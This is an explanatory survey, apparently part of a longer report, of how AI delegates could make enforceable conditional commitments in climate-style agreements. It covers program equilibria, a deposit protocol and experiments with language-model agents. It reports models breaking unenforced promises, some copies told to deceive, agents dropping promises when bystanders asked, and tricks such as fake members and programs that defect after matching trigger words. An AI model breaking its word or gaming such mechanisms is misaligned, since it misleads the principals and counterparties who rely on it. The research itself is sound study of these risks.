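Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) proved a similar result in *A commitment folk theorem* for two players who can make commitments of any kind, or none at all. In one of their examples, which involves human delegates, each spouse in a divorce can hire a flexible lawyer, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer, or a tough one, who never cooperates. Hiring a flexible lawyer is at least as good as any other choice, whatever the other spouse does, so both can settle amicably.

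This only works if each lawyer knows the other's type. Kalai and colleagues cite an argument that delegation cannot really change the outcome of a game if the other side cannot observe the delegation, although later work found exceptions. A principal that secretly changes its delegate's instructions therefore gives up much of the benefit of commitment.

### When each program waits for the other

"I will cooperate if you do" can lead to circular reasoning. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that both advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Two programs can get stuck in a similar way if each runs the other to find out what it will do. The first runs the second, which runs the first again, and neither finishes.

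Kalai and colleagues avoid the circularity by letting a commitment depend only on the other party's commitment, rather than on the resulting action. For example, a shop may promise to match the price printed in a rival's advertisement. Tennenholtz's program does the same by comparing program texts, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a single comment to one program makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the program works.

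A more tolerant program makes an effort of 0.6 if it can prove that the other program will too. Two such programs will both make the effort because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem, even though their conditions look just as circular. By this theorem, a statement has a proof whenever one can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true". Here the statement is "both programs make an effort of 0.6". Each program makes this effort if it finds a proof that the other will, so a proof of the statement would make it true. Anyone can establish this by reading the two programs. By Löb's theorem the statement then has a proof, and both programs find it and make the effort.

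The programs have to look for a proof of the good outcome. If each program instead made an effort of 0.3 whenever it could prove that the other would, the same reasoning would keep both at 0.3. The proofs are also hard to obtain for the systems people would use as delegates. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be impossible to prove anything about what a large neural network will do.

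Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that needs no proofs:

```
with a small probability: make an effort of 0.6
otherwise: run the other program against this one and copy its effort
```

If the probability is 5 per cent, two such programs run each other about 20 times on average before one stops and makes an effort of 0.6, which the others in the chain then copy. Party 2 could try to exploit the unconditional effort by always making an effort of 0.3. It would then get 0.775 in one case out of twenty and 0.721 in the rest, an average of about 0.724, which is less than the 0.748 it gets by cooperating.

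Principals don't all have to choose the same approach for their delegates to cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that Oesterheld's program and three proof-based ones all cooperate with each other, given suitable settings. The program that compares texts cooperates with none of them.

His program doesn't work well with more than two parties. With three, each run starts 1.9 further runs on average, so the number of runs keeps growing. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all programs the same random numbers, which coordinates when they stop. Without shared random numbers, programs that simulate each other cannot support every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can.

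All these results are proofs about idealised programs. In tournaments where people wrote programs to play such games, many entries relied on cruder tricks. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which programs checked whether their opponent contained a particular word. He thinks the winner contained the words other programs looked for and defected anyway.

### Filing offers instead of programs

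*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that conditional commitments may require parties to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical. Delegates can avoid this by submitting only their offers and letting a neutral rule, such as Heitzig's, compute the outcome. Heitzig's rule picks the largest combination of actions that the offers allow. Heitzig and colleagues point out that its equilibria can be read as program equilibria restricted to one class of programs. Each conditional commitment function is a small program that takes the other parties' actions as input and returns an action for the party that submitted it.

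The restriction prevents endless loops because the rule starts from the most each party has offered and only works downwards. It also limits threats. Under Tennenholtz's theorem, party 1 could threaten to make no effort, which would leave party 2 with as little as 0.667. An offer under Heitzig's rule cannot commit a party to less than business as usual, so party 2 can always refuse and get 0.721.

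Heitzig and colleagues doubt that countries would trust a central body to enforce an agreement, and ask where it would get its authority. If the offers are public, a central body would have little power over the result, because every delegate can repeat the calculation. The parties still have to trust whoever holds the deposits and measures what they do.

### A protocol for two delegates

The following protocol applies the rule to the two-party game and adds deposits.

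```
REGISTER  each principal names its delegate, the largest effort and deposit
          the delegate may promise, and an end date for its authority;
          both principals accept the same meter
FILE      before noon, each delegate files its offers in sealed form
OPEN      at noon, open all offers and discard any that exceed the limits
COMPUTE   owed[i] = the most that party i has offered
          repeat  owed[i] = the most that i has offered for what the other owes
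          until nothing changes
LOCK      if both owe 0.3, stop
          deposit[i] = 0.2 × (owed[i] − 0.3)
          take both deposits or neither; if neither, stop
CHECK     at the deadline, done[i] = the meter's reading for party i
SETTLE    shortfall[i] = owed[i] − done[i], or 0 if that is negative
          pay 0.2 × shortfall[i], up to the deposit, to the other party
          return the rest to party i
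```

An AI delegate can seal its offer with a cryptographic commitment scheme, which *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) describes. The first message fixes the offer without revealing anything about it. A later message reveals the offer and lets the other side check that it has not changed.

In both runs in the table, each delegate offers an effort of 0.6 if the other party's effort is at least 0.6, and 0.3 otherwise. In the run that fails, party 2 makes only half of the extra effort it owes. Party 1 comes first in each pair.

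| | Run that succeeds | Run that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Efforts owed | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6 |
| Deposits | 0.06, 0.06 | 0.06, 0.06 |
| Efforts measured | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.45 |
| Deposits forfeited | 0, 0 | 0, 0.03 |
| Final payoffs | 0.748, 0.748 | 0.751, 0.738 |

Without a deposit, party 2 would have gained from its shortfall, ending up with 0.768. The deposit leaves it with less than it would have got by keeping its promise.

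The charge of 0.2 is based on the payoffs. Each unit of missing effort lowers the other party's payoff by 0.18, and the first bit of shortfall raises party 2's payoff at almost exactly the same rate, after subtracting its own loss from the extra climate damage. Any charge of at least 0.18 therefore deters shortfalls of every size. The deposit has to be about twice the 0.027 that would be enough if party 2 lost all of it for any shortfall, but party 2 loses little if it accidentally misses its target by a small amount.

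If party 2 made its full effort but the meter wrongly showed 0.45, party 1 would gain 0.03, because it would receive the payment without having lost anything. The parties could remove this temptation by sending all forfeited money to a charity, but a real shortfall of that size would then leave party 1 with only 0.721.

An agreement can also fail before anyone owes anything. If party 2 offers only 0.5, party 1's condition fails, the calculation returns both parties to 0.3, and the protocol stops without moving any of their money.

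### What code can bind

The protocol can carry out the transfer but not the effort. A program that holds 0.06 of party 2's money will pay it out as written, even if party 2 has changed its mind. But the program cannot close a coal-fired power station or stop a parliament from repealing a law. For commitments like these, code can only penalize failure, and the penalty must exceed what the principal gains by breaking its promise.

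The code also depends on an accurate meter. If party 2 makes an effort of 0.45 and the meter reads 0.6, the program returns the whole deposit. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) explains that smart contracts cannot evaluate complex results and need an outside source, called an oracle, to report whether a party has performed. It suggests using an AI judge for this role. A judge could assess a report or a piece of software, but it would give the parties something new to deceive, and its assessment of a distant power station would still be limited by the data it received.

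*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes delegating a task only if someone can verify the result precisely, and otherwise dividing it until each part can be checked. A similar rule would help for conditional commitments. A delegate could promise a payment by a certain date, a limit on a named plant's emissions and publication of the plant's monthly readings, rather than "an ambitious climate policy". Some promises can't be divided into parts that can be checked, and those are better left to people.

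Heitzig and colleagues would also check in advance whether a party can deliver. If a country has agreed to cut emissions by 12 per cent, others could estimate how likely it is to succeed given its domestic situation, and then offer help or reduce what it owes. This check would be useful because a delegate may sincerely promise something that its principal's parliament will never pass. In the protocol, it would come just before the deposits.

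*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that cryptographic commitment systems bring new security risks. A thief who breaks into the program that holds the deposits could take all of them at once, which is hard to do under a treaty.

### Which treaty lessons carry over

The middle column of the table shows where each lesson comes from. The last column is argument, because that evidence concerns people and governments.

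| Lesson | Basis | For AI delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Write triggers that outsiders can test | record of the Copenhagen offers | carries over |
| Require a minimum number of members | laboratory groups, treaties | only with verified identities |
| Use a common measure | laboratory groups, student conferences | carries over |
| Respond to a breach in proportion | mathematical proof | carries over |
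| Penalise outsiders | economic models, Montreal Protocol | only if outsiders cannot return under a new name |
| Promise a part unconditionally | surveys of voters | largely unnecessary between delegates |

Delegates need testable triggers even more than governments do. EU leaders could discuss whether other countries' efforts were "comparable", but a program cannot act on that word unless someone defines it. Letting a language model decide would bring back the vagueness, since neither side could predict its answer. Meeting the trigger must also commit the delegate to act. Australia attached figures to its offers but never promised to act once others had met them, whereas the protocol above locks the deposits as soon as the conditions hold.

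Participation thresholds are easier to cheat when the participants are AI delegates rather than countries, because anyone can start another copy of a delegate. Suppose each euro contributed to a shared good is worth €0.40 to every member, and two people have each promised a euro if at least three people join. A free rider registers a fake third member that promises a euro and never pays. The two honest members contribute and end up with €0.80 each instead of the €1 they started with, while the free rider keeps its euro and gains €0.80.

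If every member must deposit its pledged money before the count, fake members can't be used to reach the threshold without contributing, because each one has to pay. Thresholds for delegates should therefore count money or measured effort where possible. An agreement that requires everyone to join needs a fixed list of verified principals, because a single fake member could block it by refusing, and deposits don't prevent that.

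Filan noticed a related trick after taking part in a tournament that allowed three entries per person. A player could have submitted two programs whose only purpose was to cooperate with the player's third program and defect against everyone else's.

A common measure helps delegates for the same reason it helps governments. Heitzig and colleagues argue that a country making a later offer has good reason to use the same measure as earlier offers, because its own might otherwise trigger nothing. Delegates can instantly convert a target from a 1990 baseline to a 2005 baseline, but their principals will still disagree about which is fairer. Speed won't help delegates agree on tailored lists either. The players in Munich failed to agree on one because each wanted the others to do more, and a delegate that pursues its principal's interests will also try to get more from the others.

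Proportional responses matter more when agreements are numerous and fast. If a faulty meter reading cancelled a whole agreement, and other agreements depended on that one, thousands could collapse before a person noticed. If the agreement instead charges for each missing unit, a small error leads only to a small payment, but principals have to tie up larger deposits.

Delegates can penalise outsiders by refusing to deal with them or by charging them more. These penalties have little effect on an outsider that can return under a new name. They also make conditional commitments more dangerous to third parties. Kalai and colleagues note, for example, that shops can sustain a monopoly price by promising to match each other's prices.

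An unconditional base loses most of its purpose when the other side uses an AI delegate. Voters like a government to promise its fair share whatever others do, but the delegate only compares payoffs, and a large base makes refusing more attractive. A small unconditional part is still useful for programs that simulate each other, because Oesterheld's program needs it to stop, though Heitzig's rule does not. A government that uses a delegate still answers to voters and may want a base for their sake.

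### Limits and revocation

A principal has to decide how much its delegate may promise. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a digital credential that ties an AI agent to a human owner and lists what the agent may do and for how long. The owner can revoke this authority early if the agent misbehaves. *AESP* (2026), a proposed economic protocol for AI agents, likewise keeps the human principal as the final authority.

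If party 2 could revoke its delegate's promise after party 1 had made its effort, the promise would give party 1 no more assurance than an ordinary pledge. A revocation should therefore stop new offers at once but leave existing obligations in force, as the National Popular Vote compact continues to bind a state that withdraws too late.

A principal may still discover that its delegate has made a terrible mistake. If either side could cancel for free during a short cooling-off period after the calculation, principals would catch many errors before anyone relies on the deal. The period would have to end before the first party acts. Tomašev and colleagues would also have contracts provide compensation for cancellation and allow renegotiation after unforeseen events. In the protocol, the deposit caps what a principal can lose by walking away, so a cautious principal can limit its risk by keeping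 the deposit small.

The principal needs to limit the delegate's total commitments as well as the size of each deal, because a delegate that may lock 0.06 at a time could do so in a hundred negotiations at once. The delegate could also promise the same 0.6 of effort to two partners, each of whom believes that its own offer brought about the increase. Agreements can prevent this by counting only effort that the party does not already owe to someone else, which requires a shared register of commitments.

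Delegates may pass tasks on to other delegates. Tomašev and colleagues warn that each agent in a long chain may simply forward an instruction that seems acceptable, so that small misunderstandings spread. A principal can reduce this danger by forbidding its delegate to pass on more authority than the delegate has, and by requiring a person to approve any promise that is large or hard to undo. Approval takes time, but a delay of a few hours matters little for an emissions agreement that lasts several years.

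### Private information

A delegate may have to reveal information to get a good deal, and the other side may then use that information against the delegate's principal. *Conditional Recall* (2025) traces the problem to the economist Kenneth Arrow, who observed that a buyer wants to inspect information before paying for it, but no longer needs to buy it after inspecting it.

*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) illustrates the harm this can do with an example of two countries on the verge of war over a territory. Suppose country 2 would win with a probability of 60 per cent if its army is strong and 30 per cent if it is weak, and each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the territory's value by fighting. Country 1 does not know which army it faces. If it thinks a strong one is less than 60 per cent likely, it does best to offer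 a fifth of the territory, which only a weak country 2 would accept. A strong country 2 refuses, and they fight. On average, country 2 then gets half of the territory's value and country 1 gets three tenths, so the war destroys the remaining fifth.

Country 2 could let inspectors confirm its strength, but they would also discover a weak point that country 1 could attack, so it keeps them out. DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making the disclosure conditional as well. Country 2 commits to revealing the information only if country 1's commitment already guarantees country 2 a share of 0.6 and rules out attacking the weak point. Country 2 then gets 0.6 and country 1 gets 0.4, so both do better than they would in a war where country 2 is strong.

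Parties have less need for conditional commitments if they can reveal one fact at a time. If a strong country 2 could prove its strength without exposing its weak point, it would do so unconditionally, and country 1 would conclude that any country that refused was weak. Delegates should therefore be able to prove single facts, such as that their principal can afford the deposit. A delegate that shows its entire code may also reveal the worst offer it would accept. If party 1 learned that party 2 would accept anything above 0.721, it would offer barely more than that.

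DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that conditional disclosure can support every efficient outcome that gives each party at least what it could secure on its own. They also outline programs that achieve this, though a dishonest opponent can exploit these programs slightly. In 2022 they thought existing systems could not provide the necessary transparency.

### Races to commit first

In the two-party game, a party that commits first can use a threshold offer to get a payoff of 0.772 and leave the other with 0.721. Even a country with a fast legislature would need months to make such a commitment, but AI delegates could race to make one in milliseconds. If both locked in such an offer before reading the other's, no deal would satisfy both offers, and each party would get 0.721.

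Sealed filing removes the advantage of filing first, because neither delegate sees the other's offer before filing its own. But both may still file demanding offers, and either can still publish an irrevocable demand before the filing period opens. A principal's best defence is to instruct its delegate in advance to refuse very unequal deals, and to let the other side verify the instruction. Party 2 loses almost nothing by refusing here, but party 1 loses about 0.05. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* also mentions research on "safe Pareto improvements", which restrict the parties' commitments in ways that are guaranteed not to harm any of them.

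Some disputes can't be settled with an equal split because only one party can have the thing they both want. Suppose each delegate can fight for an item or give way. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing, and if both give way, neither gets anything. Delegates that randomise independently can get at most 3.125 each on average, but if they toss a coin to decide who gives way, each gets 5 on average.

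Kalai and colleagues show how the parties can toss the coin without trusting anyone. Each party submits a sealed number, either 1 or 2, and their contract gives the item to party 1 if the numbers match and to party 2 if they differ. A party that picks its number at random has an even chance of getting the item whatever the other party submits, so neither can rig the result.

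## What experiments with AI agents have found

The case for AI delegates in the previous section rests mostly on proofs about idealised programs. Researchers have also tested AI agents that negotiate and make commitments, first in climate simulations and more recently in games between language models, the systems behind chatbots. In these experiments, enforced agreements usually increased cooperation, but agents often broke promises that nobody enforced.

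### Climate simulations

*AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (2022) introduced RICE-N, which adds negotiation, trade and tariffs to RICE, Nordhaus's model of regional economies and the climate. Each region has an artificial agent that makes its decisions and learns by reinforcement, trying out actions and gradually favouring those that brought higher rewards. In each five-year step, the regions first negotiate and then choose their emission cuts and tariffs within the limits of their agreements. The organisers of a competition for better negotiation procedures supplied a version with 27 agents, according to *Explore the possibility of advancing climate negotiations* (2023).

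Heitzig and colleagues entered their conditional offers in this competition. The offers could cover emission cuts, consumption, and tariffs on clean imports. The results in RICE-N were so mixed that the team chose not to use them as evidence.

Agents trained with the competition's learning algorithm also played the two-party game from the first section. The parties' combined payoff is 1.442 without an agreement, and the highest possible is 1.496. The agents reached about 1.47, roughly half of the gain that simple offers of 0.6 for 0.6 would have brought.

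The algorithm is probably more to blame than the offers, because players who followed a simpler learning rule quickly found the best outcome. Heitzig and colleagues suspect two weaknesses in the algorithm. It treated effort levels as separate options, so an agent could not move smoothly from one to the next. Each agent also had to learn while the others were changing their behavior. A better offer benefits an agent only after the others have responded to it, and by then the agent may have given it up.

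To keep agents from getting stuck at too much effort, the team let them rank their offers so that a lower offer could take priority. This helped in small groups, but in large ones a single bad ranking could push everyone's effort too high, so the team added a voting rule. They also tried rewarding agents first for the group's total payoff and only later for their own, but this did not significantly improve results. Real delegates who learn by trial and error may have similar trouble, even under a rule that works well for perfectly rational parties.

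Later work with RICE-N compared bilateral negotiation with a climate club that charges outsiders a tariff. The club held together in every configuration tested, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). This agrees with Nordhaus's result for low carbon prices but is weak confirmation, since RICE-N builds on his model.

Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation*, tested penalties in a different simulation. Each year from 2016 to 2085, four agents with identical costs proposed deals in pairs. The proposer promised an effort of 0, 0.5 or 1 on cutting methane and requested an effort in return. The agents then accepted or rejected the proposals and chose what to do. An agent that did less than it had agreed received a fixed penalty, however small the shortfall.

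The table shows the range over three runs with medium climate damage. Payoffs are negative because they include only costs, and they exclude the penalties.

| Penalty | Combined payoff | Peak warming | Highest average commitment by any agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −89.5 to −88.2 | 1.54–1.56°C | – |
| Low | −85.9 to −85.1 | 1.47–1.48°C | 0.68 |
| Medium | −85.6 to −85.3 | 1.47°C | 0.83 |
| High | −88.5 to −85.7 | 1.47–1.48°C | 0.32 |

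For comparison, four agents that all made the same fixed effort got −87.1. Agents with non-binding deals did worse, although an agent that reduced its effort while the other three kept theirs gained only about 0.4 per cent. With a low penalty, the agents broke between 5 and 15 of 69 commitments, and with a medium penalty they broke none.

Under a high penalty, the agents kept their commitments but promised much less. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues conclude that harsh penalties discourage ambition. The smaller promises fit this conclusion, but peak warming stayed as low as under the medium penalty, so the agents evidently did not return to free riding. A charge that grows with the shortfall, like the one in the previous section's protocol, might discourage ambition less, but this experiment did not test one.

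### Contracts between learning agents

In 2023, Phillip Christoffersen, Andreas Haupt and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proposed letting learning agents sign formal contracts that transfer reward between them based on their actions. That year, Richard Willis and Michael Luck studied agents' commitments to give away part of their reward.

Suppose two agents get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each agent then does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Now suppose each is committed to giving the other 40 per cent of whatever it earns. If the other agent cooperates, defecting brings only 1.8 instead of 2. If the other defects, cooperating brings 1.2 instead of 1. Both agents therefore cooperate, and their payments to each other cancel out.

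Both sides usually have to agree to the transfers. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that one-sided promises of payment do not lead to cooperation in a game of this kind. It also reports that some versions of Haupt's contracts rule out inefficient outcomes but can divide the gain very unequally.

According to Wyse, Bustos and colleagues' *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), the agents in this early work only bargained over a number in a ready-made contract. Language models can propose terms of their own, which is closer to what a delegate would have to do.

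### Contracts and mediators for language models

Tewolde and colleagues compared several ways of getting language models to cooperate. They used four games in which each player has an incentive to defect, and told every model to maximise its own points. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasoned step by step before answering. Every model played with every other.

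Without any mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time, but contributed only about a fifth of the time in the public goods game. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) had found that models built to reason become free riders in such games, but in the newer experiment, models that did not reason step by step also defected.

The researchers then tried four mechanisms:

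- **Repetition.** The same players met again and remembered the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players changed partners each round and saw their new partners' records.
- **A mediator.** Players could let a program choose for them, and its choice depended on how many others had done the same. It might contribute for everyone if all had joined, for example, and otherwise for nobody, much like a minimum participation rule.
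- **A contract.** Players agreed on payments that depended on what each of them did.

The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. In the public goods game, three players had one point each, and every point contributed gave all three players half a point, so contributing left a player half a point worse off than keeping the point. A contract could let each contributor collect 0.3 points from each of the other two. Contributing would then leave a player 0.1 points better off whatever the others did, and the payments would cancel out if all three contributed. About 94 per cent of the contracts proposed for this game made contributing at least as good as any other choice.

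The table shows how much of the possible gain the players achieved, where 0 per cent means that everybody defected and 100 per cent that everybody cooperated. The last column converts the average payoffs in the public goods game to the same scale.

| Mechanism | All four games | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 3% |
| Reputation, with partners' partners' records | 23% | 10% |
| Reputation, with partners' records only | 32% | 17% |
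| Repetition | 59% | 33% |
| Mediator | 70% | 47% |
| Contract | 80% | 88% |

In theory, contracts, mediators, repetition and the fuller version of reputation can all support full cooperation. The models made much better use of contracts and mediators, which bind players in advance, than of the other two. Mediators did worse than contracts partly because GPT-4o and Qwen3 often failed to hand over their decision even when doing so would have benefited them. The models mostly gave self-interested reasons for cooperating, so binding mechanisms like these do not depend on delegates being kind.

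The researchers also simulated users who gradually switch to whichever model earns most. Cooperation rose to nearly 100 per cent with contracts, mediators or repetition, but fell even further without any such mechanism. This is encouraging because competition between providers will probably favour agents that earn more for the people they represent.

A principal, however, cares about its own payoff, not the total. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points in the public goods game with contracts, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody had contributed. Qwen3 averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 that full cooperation brings. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice". Claude's average is very uncertain (±0.62), so a few bad contracts may explain it. Even so, a principal would want the limit proposed in the previous section on what its delegate can sign away.

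### Contracts in code and in ordinary language

Wyse and colleagues tested whether it matters how a contract is written. In their game, two players cross a board of red and blue squares and give up a chip of the matching colour for each square they enter. One starts with red chips and the other with blue. A player earns 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for every chip left over.

The players could promise to pay for some of each other's later moves, but they could break these promises. In some games, they could also negotiate a contract before the first move. One version turned the agreement into code that listed the squares and transferred the chips automatically. A player who could not pay scored zero. In another, an AI judge read the negotiation before each move and decided whether the agreement covered that move.

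Six models each played against a copy of themselves on 80 boards. With contracts in code, they earned 89 per cent of the highest possible total, compared with 77 per cent without a contract. The difference was clear on boards where each player needed the other's chips:

| | Games in which both players reached the goal |
|---|---|
| No contract | 61% |
| Contract in code | 79% |
| Contract in ordinary language | 46% |

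Contracts in ordinary language were worse than no contract, even though they covered as much as contracts in code. Both covered about 2.6 squares per game, usually too few for both players to reach the goal, so the players still had to trade. Players with a contract in ordinary language made fewer offers and accepted fewer. When they refused a trade, they cited the contract 94 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for players with a contract in code. They apparently relied on the contract even though it was insufficient. A delegate that signs a vague climate deal could make the same mistake, so it should check what the deal leaves undone.

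On boards where only one player needed help, contracts in code raised the weaker player's average score by 68 per cent, while the stronger player made no significant gain. In about half of these contracts, both players covered the same number of squares, so the stronger player did not use its advantage. A different type of contract let players promise each other points for reaching the goal, but on 39 per cent of these boards only one player was to receive any points. The delegates readily signed contracts, doing so 86 per cent of the time, but the contracts were not necessarily good ones.

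### Promises that nobody enforces

In the same game without contracts, players failed to honour 32 per cent of their promises to pay for a move. The rate ranged from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for a small Qwen3 model, with GPT-4.1 at 23 per cent. Some players had run out of chips, so not every failure was deliberate.

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told a model what it had publicly announced and what the other players had announced, then asked what it would do. Nine models played six kinds of game once each and broke their announcements in 56.6 per cent of cases on average.

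This figure overstates how often the models exploited others, because some of the broken promises harmed nobody. For example, a player that had said it would not volunteer might do so after all when nobody else was going to. Models broke their word 73 per cent of the time when they could gain without hurting the group, and 38 per cent of the time when they gained at the group's expense.

The public goods game is the closest to a commons agreement. Players announced a contribution of 0 to 5 tokens, but they always earned the most by keeping all their tokens. In groups of three, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and the larger Qwen3 model broke 83 per cent of their announcements. One announcement in six was to contribute nothing, and a selfish player has no reason to break that promise, so these models broke practically every promise to contribute. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke 42 per cent of its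 announcements.

The small Qwen3 model broke none of its promises, although a model of the same name and size broke nearly all of its own in the board game. A principal therefore cannot judge from one test whether a model will keep its promises in other settings.

The models had not chosen these announcements. Their instructions were to maximise their payout in a game with no later rounds, and breaking a promise carried no other penalty. They might behave better if their principals told them to protect a reputation. But most of the models usually did not mention in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. An instruction against deliberate deception may therefore not be enough, and a delegate probably needs an explicit list of what it has promised.

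Such a list would also help with releasing agents from promises. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) placed agents in a simulated workplace where several people could send them messages. Only the person who received a promise should be able to release the agent from it. Smaller models kept promises even after that person had released them, while larger models and those that reason step by step dropped a promise when anyone told them to. Nearly all the models took up a released promise again when a bystander asked. Giving the agents the correct rule helped, and they could then keep their own record of which promises were still in force.

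Agents can also promise things they cannot do, which is the subject of *Empty Commitments* (2026). For example, an agent might promise to remember something when it has no way to store information. No penalty can make an agent keep such a promise, which is another reason for the advance check described in the previous section.

### Programs that others can read

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can use the kind of readable programs Tennenholtz described. They first gave models 239 programs written for the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which a player always scores higher by defecting, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was correct about 88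 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless ones.

This is impressive, but a delegate that misreads one program in eight should not risk much on its reading. The test also did not cover how the programs would treat a partner that defects, which a delegate would need to know before relying on another program's threat.

In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played against each other in two games: the prisoner's dilemma and a game in which players collect coins on a grid and can take coins that belong to the other. After every ten rounds, each copy could read the other's last program and write a new one. The researchers told some copies to maximise their score, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped.

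The honest agents lost a modest amount to the other two kinds, and the deceptive agents did not earn much more than their opponents. When the researchers simulated a population in which the more successful kinds spread, honest and deceptive populations could both persist in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the coin game, agents that simply maximised their score took over.

Programs inspected each other's code most in the first round and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler and relied mostly on ordinary reciprocity, responding to the other player's earlier moves. The experiment compared agents given different instructions. It did not compare programs with readable code to programs with hidden code, so it cannot show how much cooperation the readable code added.

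### How far the results apply to real delegates

| Experiment | Who played | What made agents keep their promises |
|---|---|---|
| Heitzig and colleagues | learning agents | the simulation allowed no breaches |
| Moll-Elsborg and colleagues | four learning agents with identical costs | a fixed penalty, or nothing |
| Tewolde and colleagues | six language models in all combinations | automatic payments and mediators |
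| Wyse and colleagues | two copies of the same model | automatic transfers for contracts, nothing for other promises |
| Shi and colleagues | one model at a time, told what others had announced | nothing |
| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | two copies of the same model, often with different instructions | each program acted automatically |

The successful contracts were all enforced perfectly by software that had an exact record of what each player had done and could move points or chips at once. The results therefore apply best to delegates that trade money, data or computing time. For a promise to close a power station, they show at most what delegates might agree to if somebody else solved the enforcement problem. Heitzig and colleagues add that agents in RICE-N can see each other's emission cuts and capital and always report them truthfully, whereas real governments may get such figures late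 or get false ones.

The games were also small, and the agents usually knew all the payoffs. A climate delegate would have to estimate what an agreement is worth to other governments and even to their own. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) comes closer to real talks by turning position papers from a role-played climate conference into games in which many parties make a series of binding deals. But real governments might have written quite different papers.

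Copies of one model may cooperate more easily than different models because they reason alike. Tewolde and colleagues avoided this problem by mixing models. They also replaced the names of games and actions with neutral labels, so that models could not simply repeat a familiar answer. Even so, instructing models to maximise their points makes the game an obvious test of strategy. Models instructed this way are a reasonable stand-in for a selfish principal, but a worse one for a government that also cares about fairness, allies and the next election.

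These agents also cannot replace people in tests of a treaty. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared models with human players in a repeated public goods game. Eight of eleven models contributed about as much as people do in the first round, but none did by the last. Human contributions usually decline, whereas seven of the models contributed more at the end than at the start. A delegate need not behave like a human, but a designer who wants to know how voters or ministers would respond still has to ask people.

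Most of these experiments used models weaker than those now available. In Tewolde and colleagues' tests, the more capable models generally handled mediators and contracts better, so newer models may achieve more with them. Newer models may also be better at finding loopholes, and none of these experiments gave agents much opportunity to falsify a meter's readings, register fake members or rewrite a contract's code. The language-model experiments also left out the matching rates and step-by-step conditional offers described earlier. A useful next test would give mixed groups of current models those tools, along with private information and an imperfect meter, and measure each principal's gain as well as the total.
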